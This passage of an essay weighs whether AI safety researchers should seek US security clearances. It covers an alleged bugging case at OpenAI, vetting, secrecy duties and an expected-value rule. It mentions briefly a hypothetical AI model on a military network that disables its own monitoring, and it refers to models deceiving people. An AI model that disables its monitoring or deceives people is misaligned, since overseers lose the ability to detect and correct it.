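Ten days after that deadline, federal officials announced that they had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. The engineer, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had worked there since July 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). OpenAI found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Executives met in the room, often to discuss confidential research and dealings with government.

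*FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story published by The Times of Israel, reports that security footage showed the engineer near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which recorded him checking behind the television. Engadget adds that on 5 October the company's security staff found a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and identity card.

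The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is charged with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He first appeared in court on 13 October. He had not entered a plea when the case became public, because federal courts do not take pleas to serious charges at a first appearance. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

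Attorney General Todd Blanche called the alleged plot a serious threat to national security. But the criminal complaint does not explain what the engineer wanted to do with the recordings. He may have intended them for a foreign government or a rival company, or he may have had a private motive. He may also be acquitted.

The case shows that developers need to worry about their own staff, but it is weak evidence for government vetting. No public information suggests that anything in the engineer's past would have alarmed an investigator. A clearance requirement would have kept him out only because it excludes nearly all foreigners. OpenAI caught him by using cameras, searching its offices and paying attention to who was entering which room, measures that work just as well against an American with a clean record.

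### Civil liberties and foreign talent

Employees have good reason to worry about what happens to their private information. People who apply for a government job choose to fill in the clearance questionnaire, but an engineer who has worked at a company for five years might have to answer similar questions or lose her job. The public text of NSPM-11 sets no specific rules on what agencies may do with information they collect while helping a company, how long they may keep it or whether an employee can challenge a mistake. Its promise to respect civil liberties is about the government's use of AI, not about vetting employees.

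Officials might also use vetting to punish critics. Trump's order to suspend clearances at SentinelOne affected only a few people. If everyone who worked on a frontier model needed government approval, a similar order could stop a company's research and end the careers of people who had spoken out about its dangers. Judges would probably defer to officials, as they generally do over clearances. Horowitz doubts whether anyone trusts the present White House to carry out a policy that depends on restraint, and vetting would depend heavily on restraint.

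A strict rule would also drive away foreign researchers, who make up a large part of the field. Some would go to companies in London, Toronto or Beijing, where American officials would know less about their work. American law generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Companies therefore could not easily adopt a citizens-only policy on their own, but the government could impose one.

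Some government help is still reasonable, because a company cannot find out that a job applicant has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer, while the FBI might already know. The least harmful approach would be to check only people who can copy or alter the most powerful models, whatever their nationality. Anyone who failed would be told why in general terms and could appeal to someone outside the agency that made the decision. A company with 3,000 employees might then need to check 100 of them, and a foreign researcher who failed could still do other work there.

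## Should a safety researcher seek a clearance before it is needed?

Researchers who study how AI models behave should usually not seek a clearance, because they would learn little they need from classified material and would face restrictions on what they can publish. Those who work on nuclear risks, cyberattacks or foreign AI programmes have a much better case for getting one before a crisis. But nobody in the United States can get a clearance just to have it ready. A researcher would have to find a job, consultancy or fellowship that involves classified work now, and decide whether that work is worth doing for its own sake.

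### The case for going early

The wait is the simplest reason to start early. A contractor's employee waits about eight months on average for a first Top Secret clearance, and longer for SCI access. In March 2026, contractors told a committee that advises the government on classified contracts that problems with nominating their staff for SCI had gone unresolved for more than a year (NISPPAC, 2026).

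Contractors may also be unable to get investigations done faster. DCSA's *FAQs*, a page for contractors' security officers, says the agency no longer speeds up selected investigations on request. An agency that hires a researcher directly might still be able to pay for priority processing, but a researcher who plans to work through a contractor can't count on it.

A safety researcher can keep her present job while she waits for a clearance. Under the eCFR, a contractor can request an investigation once she has accepted its written job offer, as long as she will start within 45 days of becoming eligible.

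Earning officials' trust takes longer than getting a clearance. A researcher can't speed this up much, because officials need time to see whether her advice is good and whether she keeps their confidences.

Researchers who wait may also find the positions filled. If the first AI advisers recommend people they already know, a better researcher who arrives three years later may struggle to be heard. This seems plausible for senior advisory posts, which are few and held for years. It seems less so for technical work, since a government that starts to take AI seriously usually creates more jobs, as Britain's did.

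### The case for waiting

A government that urgently needs an expert can give her access within weeks through an interim clearance, or on the same day in an emergency. This helps famous researchers most, because officials already know of them. A little-known specialist has more to gain from seeking a clearance early, because officials won't think of her in a crisis unless they have already met her.

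Access granted in a hurry is less dependable, though. The eCFR normally limits temporary eligibility to a year for contractors. Officials can withdraw it if damaging information turns up, and the researcher has no right to appeal.

Someone who seeks a clearance early may also wait years for relevant work. A cleared employee does what the contract requires, so an expert on deception in AI models could spend two years modernising an agency's computer systems. Meanwhile she would lose her up-to-date knowledge of the newest models, which the government would want from her in a crisis.

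### When eligibility lapses

Eligibility generally stays current for two years after someone leaves a cleared job (Kyzer 2026, *Could Veterans Soon Have Five Years to Return to Cleared Work*). The U.S. Army gives the same 24-month limit for a break in federal service, and counts contractor work as federal service for this purpose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the same limit to its own clearances (*Reinstatement of access authorization*).

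If a researcher returns to cleared work within two years, her new employer's security office can usually restore her record within three working days, according to *Sitting in LOJ?*, a post on a job board's blog. After two years, she needs a new investigation. Only an employer with a facility clearance can make the request, so a researcher who has returned to a small non-profit can't do it herself.

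The limit matters much less to someone who stays with a cleared employer. DCSA's *Management of the Defense Information System for Security (DISS)* lets a contractor end an employee's access when a project finishes but keep her eligible for as long as the contractor reasonably expects her to need access again. There is no deadline for giving her new classified work. She remains in continuous vetting, takes security training every year and keeps reporting changes in her life.

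A large research centre could keep an AI expert ready for years between classified projects. It could also hire someone who is already eligible and keep her record active before it has classified work for her. But the rules bar it from requesting new investigations just to build up a "cache of cleared employees". This favours institutions that already have cleared staff over a non-profit that has none.

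The two-year period may get longer. ClearanceJobs reports that a DCSA official has raised the possibility of three years, and Congress has ordered a study that considers five years for veterans. Neither change had happened by July 2026. Kyzer would go further and let clearance holders do more to maintain their own eligibility while they work elsewhere. That would help a researcher who leaves government for a non-profit, but not one who has never had a sponsor.

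### Secrecy for life

The non-disclosure agreement that every clearance holder signs still binds a researcher after her access ends. If she isn't sure whether something is classified, she must ask an official before disclosing it.

People with SCI access sign a further agreement to submit their writing for government review before showing it to anyone uncleared, if it might contain SCI or describes the activities that produce it. The agency is supposed to reply within 30 working days. Skipping the review can be costly even if the writer reveals no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it, although the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified.

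These rules are a particular problem in AI because public research often rediscovers what someone already knows in secret. For example, a researcher might read a classified report on how a foreign group gets around a model's safeguards. Six months later, her student independently discovers the same method and asks her to co-author a paper. An uncleared supervisor could post it that afternoon, but she may have to wait six weeks for officials to answer, and if they ask her to remove a paragraph, she can't tell her student why.

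### Foreign contacts and personal data

Clearance holders have to report private foreign travel, normally in advance, and close or continuing contact with foreigners. The Department of Defense (2020) extended the directive behind these duties to all contractor staff eligible for access, so the duties apply even to someone who isn't currently reading anything secret. Reporting is a minor chore for most people, but an AI researcher with close friends in several countries and a conference abroad every few months would have to do it constantly.

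The application form is more intrusive. The applicant must give her relatives' names, addresses, telephone numbers and dates of birth, and disclose her debts and foreign contacts. DCSA also runs checks on the spouse or live-in partner of anyone who applies for Top Secret access. The completed form would be very useful to a spy who wanted to pressure her.

Spies have already stolen such files. The breach announced in 2015 involved about 22.1 million personnel security records and resulted from two linked Chinese attacks, according to ClearanceJobs' *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2025). In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI misuse, described how the theft could expose people who weren't in the files. CIA officers posing as diplomats had their records in a different database,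 so Chinese officials could look for supposed diplomats who were missing from the stolen one. According to Ladish, the United States had to withdraw officers from posts around the world.

If clearance records were stolen again, a safety researcher with access to a developer's unreleased models would be an obvious target. The government has tightened its security since 2015, but she can't take back the answers she gives on her application, and the relatives she names there may never have agreed to the risk.

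### Limits on public warning

Suppose a cleared researcher learns that a model on a secret military network has disabled its own monitoring. She can tell her supervisor or an inspector general. A 1998 law also gives employees and contractors of intelligence agencies a way to take urgent concerns to the congressional intelligence committees. She can't warn other safety researchers or the public, and would risk prosecution if she went to a reporter. An uncleared researcher who found the same behaviour in a commercial model could publish it, subject to any agreement with the developer.

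People with clearances may still discuss public evidence, but holding a clearance can make them more cautious about doing so. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, gave two reasons in an article kept by the National Security Archive. Clearance holders fear losing jobs that depend on their clearances. Many have also spent a lifetime proving they can keep secrets, and being trusted becomes part of who they are.

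In *Secrecy, Whistleblowing*, Ellsberg argues that wrongdoing usually stays hidden even when many people know about it and any one of them could reveal it. He was not neutral, since he had leaked thousands of pages and wanted others to do the same. But his point about jobs is hard to dispute, because a researcher whose salary depends on classified contracts has more to lose from angering an official than one who lives on charitable grants.

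### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

In late 1968, Daniel Ellsberg told Henry Kissinger, who was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser, how receiving special clearances would affect him. Kissinger had often worked with Top Secret material as a consultant, but he would soon receive perhaps 15 or 20 clearances above that level. Ellsberg had held several such clearances himself. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the account from Ellsberg's memoir.

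At first Kissinger would be thrilled by the new information. Then, for about two weeks, he would feel like a fool for having written about policy for years without it. After that, he would start to think that everyone who lacked it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that secret reports leave out a great deal and are often wrong.

In the meantime, Ellsberg said, Kissinger would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the same clearances. Whenever such a person gave him advice, he would wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" The question is so hard to answer that people eventually stop asking it and stop listening. He would also have to hide what he knew, so he would treat conversations with outsiders as a way to influence what they believed.

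This was one man's experience, recalled in a memoir more than 30 years later, but it explains how an intelligent official could come to ignore good advice without meaning to. A safety researcher who gets a clearance might likewise start to dismiss her old colleagues in Berkeley, although they know more than she does about why models deceive people.

Ellsberg's timetable also supports seeking a clearance early. An expert who first gets access during a crisis would be advising the government in her first two weeks, when she is most excited by what she is reading and least able to judge it. An expert who had been reading classified reports for three years would know how often they are wrong.

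### Cleared scientists who dissented

Some scientists have kept their clearances and still opposed the government in public. In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both advised the government on secret weapons work, argued in *Scientific American* that decoys and other fairly cheap measures could defeat a planned defence against nuclear missiles.

Readers could check the physics for themselves. Officials also could not easily reply that secret evidence would change the two men's minds, because both had worked with such evidence for years. The following year senators split 50 to 50 over whether to block the system's successor, and in 1972 a treaty with the Soviet Union strictly limited missile defences.

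Bethe and Garwin don't deserve all the credit, because many other scientists and people who lived near the planned sites also opposed the system. Their example also doesn't apply to every AI researcher. Bethe and Garwin could make their case from public physics, but a researcher whose best evidence is a classified test result could not do the same.

### A simple decision rule

A rough calculation can help a researcher decide whether preparing for a crisis is a good enough reason to get a clearance:

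Expected months of access gained = chance that a relevant crisis comes while her clearance is live × months of waiting saved

Suppose a researcher has a 0.2 chance of needing a clearance, and applying early would save her eight months. She gains 1.6 months of access on average. If emergency routes would reduce the time saved to one month, the average gain falls to 0.2 months, or about six days.

| Assumption | Chance of a crisis | Months saved | Expected gain (months) |
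| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average contractor wait | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Average wait across government | 0.2 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Interim clearance within two months | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Emergency route | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Contractor wait, eligibility lasts three years | 0.28 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Contractor wait, eligibility lasts five years | 0.43 | 8 | 3.4 |

The government-wide figure uses the Performance Accountability Council's projection of 146 days for Top Secret cases in April to June 2026, which excludes the slowest tenth of cases. The last two rows are based on an assumed steady risk of about 11 per cent a year, or 0.2 over two years. Under that assumption, extending eligibility to five years would more than double the value of getting cleared early.

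Any estimate of the chance of a crisis is a guess, and reasonable people could put it several times higher or lower. The wait for a clearance is easier to estimate, but it depends on how willing the government is to take risks at the time. The wait could also grow if a crisis led hundreds of people to apply at once.

The rule does not account for the chance that no one would show her classified material. If the chance that an agency calls her is only one in four, the expected gain falls from 1.6 months to 0.4. It falls further if a cleared colleague could give the same advice. Officials are more likely to call someone they know, so a clearance without a working relationship with them is worth much less than the table suggests.

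It also treats every month as equally valuable. An attack on the electrical grid might be over in a week, so an expert who arrived a month later would be no use. A late start would matter less in a slower crisis, such as a long investigation into a stolen model.

Most importantly, the rule counts only crises. A specialist in cyberattacks could use intelligence about real hackers in her ordinary work every month, which may be worth far more to her than 1.6 months of access in an emergency. The rule also omits the drawbacks of a clearance. She must keep secrets for the rest of her life, though her eligibility might last two years after she leaves. For a researcher who rarely needs secrets and publishes often, even a gain of 3.4 months is probably too small to justify that lifelong duty.

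### Dividing the work

Safety researchers don't all have to make the same choice. As a group they need some people who can read the intelligence and others who can speak freely.

| Arrangement | Careers it fits best | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few cleared people in each organisation | Cyber and weapons specialists at larger institutes | Colleagues must take some advice on trust |
| A cleared intermediary | Independent researchers and small non-profits | The intermediary may leave out something important |
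| A government fellowship | People early in their careers who may want to work in policy | Secrecy duties outlast a short post |
| Staying uncleared | Researchers on model behaviour, public critics and most foreign citizens | They can't check claims based on intelligence |

An institute with 50 researchers might have three or four with clearances, but a group of five can't easily spare even one person for this. The cleared researchers could steer the institute's public work towards useful questions, although they couldn't always explain their reasons. If one of them advises the director to drop a project, she can't tell whether he has read something important or just dislikes it. Having more than one cleared person helps, because they can challenge each other.

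Small groups would do better to work through an organisation that already has cleared staff, such as MITRE or a national laboratory. The intermediary can ask them technical questions without revealing why it is asking. In some cases a researcher can become a consultant to a cleared contractor. The Code of Federal Regulations treats her as the contractor's employee for security purposes, so she needs a personal clearance but her own organisation doesn't need a facility clearance. She can normally read classified material only on the contractor's premises, so she doesn't have to store it. This looks like the most practical route for an independent cyber researcher who wants to do a few weeks of classified work a year.

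Fellowships suit people who don't yet know whether they would like government work. Horizon offers them, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has long sent scientists to agencies and Congress, usually for a year at a time. Some of these posts require a clearance. A fellow learns how officials make decisions and meets people who may call her later. She keeps this experience and these contacts after her eligibility lapses, and LawAI lists them among the main attractions of short government service. A fellow who hopes to publish widely afterwards is better off looking for a post without SCI access.

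People who protect model weights have a stronger reason to work closely with government. Ladish argues that companies need the government's best hackers to test whether their defences would stop a foreign state, and could use its help in vetting staff. But he also worries about the government having exclusive control of such a powerful technology, because governments have often abused their powers. That is a reason for other safety researchers to go without a clearance, since if all the leading ones held one, the people best able to criticise a secret AI programme would have promised not to talk about it.

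Most safety researchers should therefore stay uncleared, but the field would be worse off if all of them did. Officials who wanted advice on a secret report would then have to rely on their own staff, established contractors and AI companies, which may have an interest in the answer.

An undecided researcher can prepare without applying. DCSA lists faulty paperwork and long periods abroad among the most common causes of delay, so she can look through the form now, keep a record of her addresses and foreign trips, and note who in the United States could confirm what she did overseas. If she uses cannabis, she can stop. She can also offer to help CAISI with unclassified tests, which would give officials a reason to remember her.
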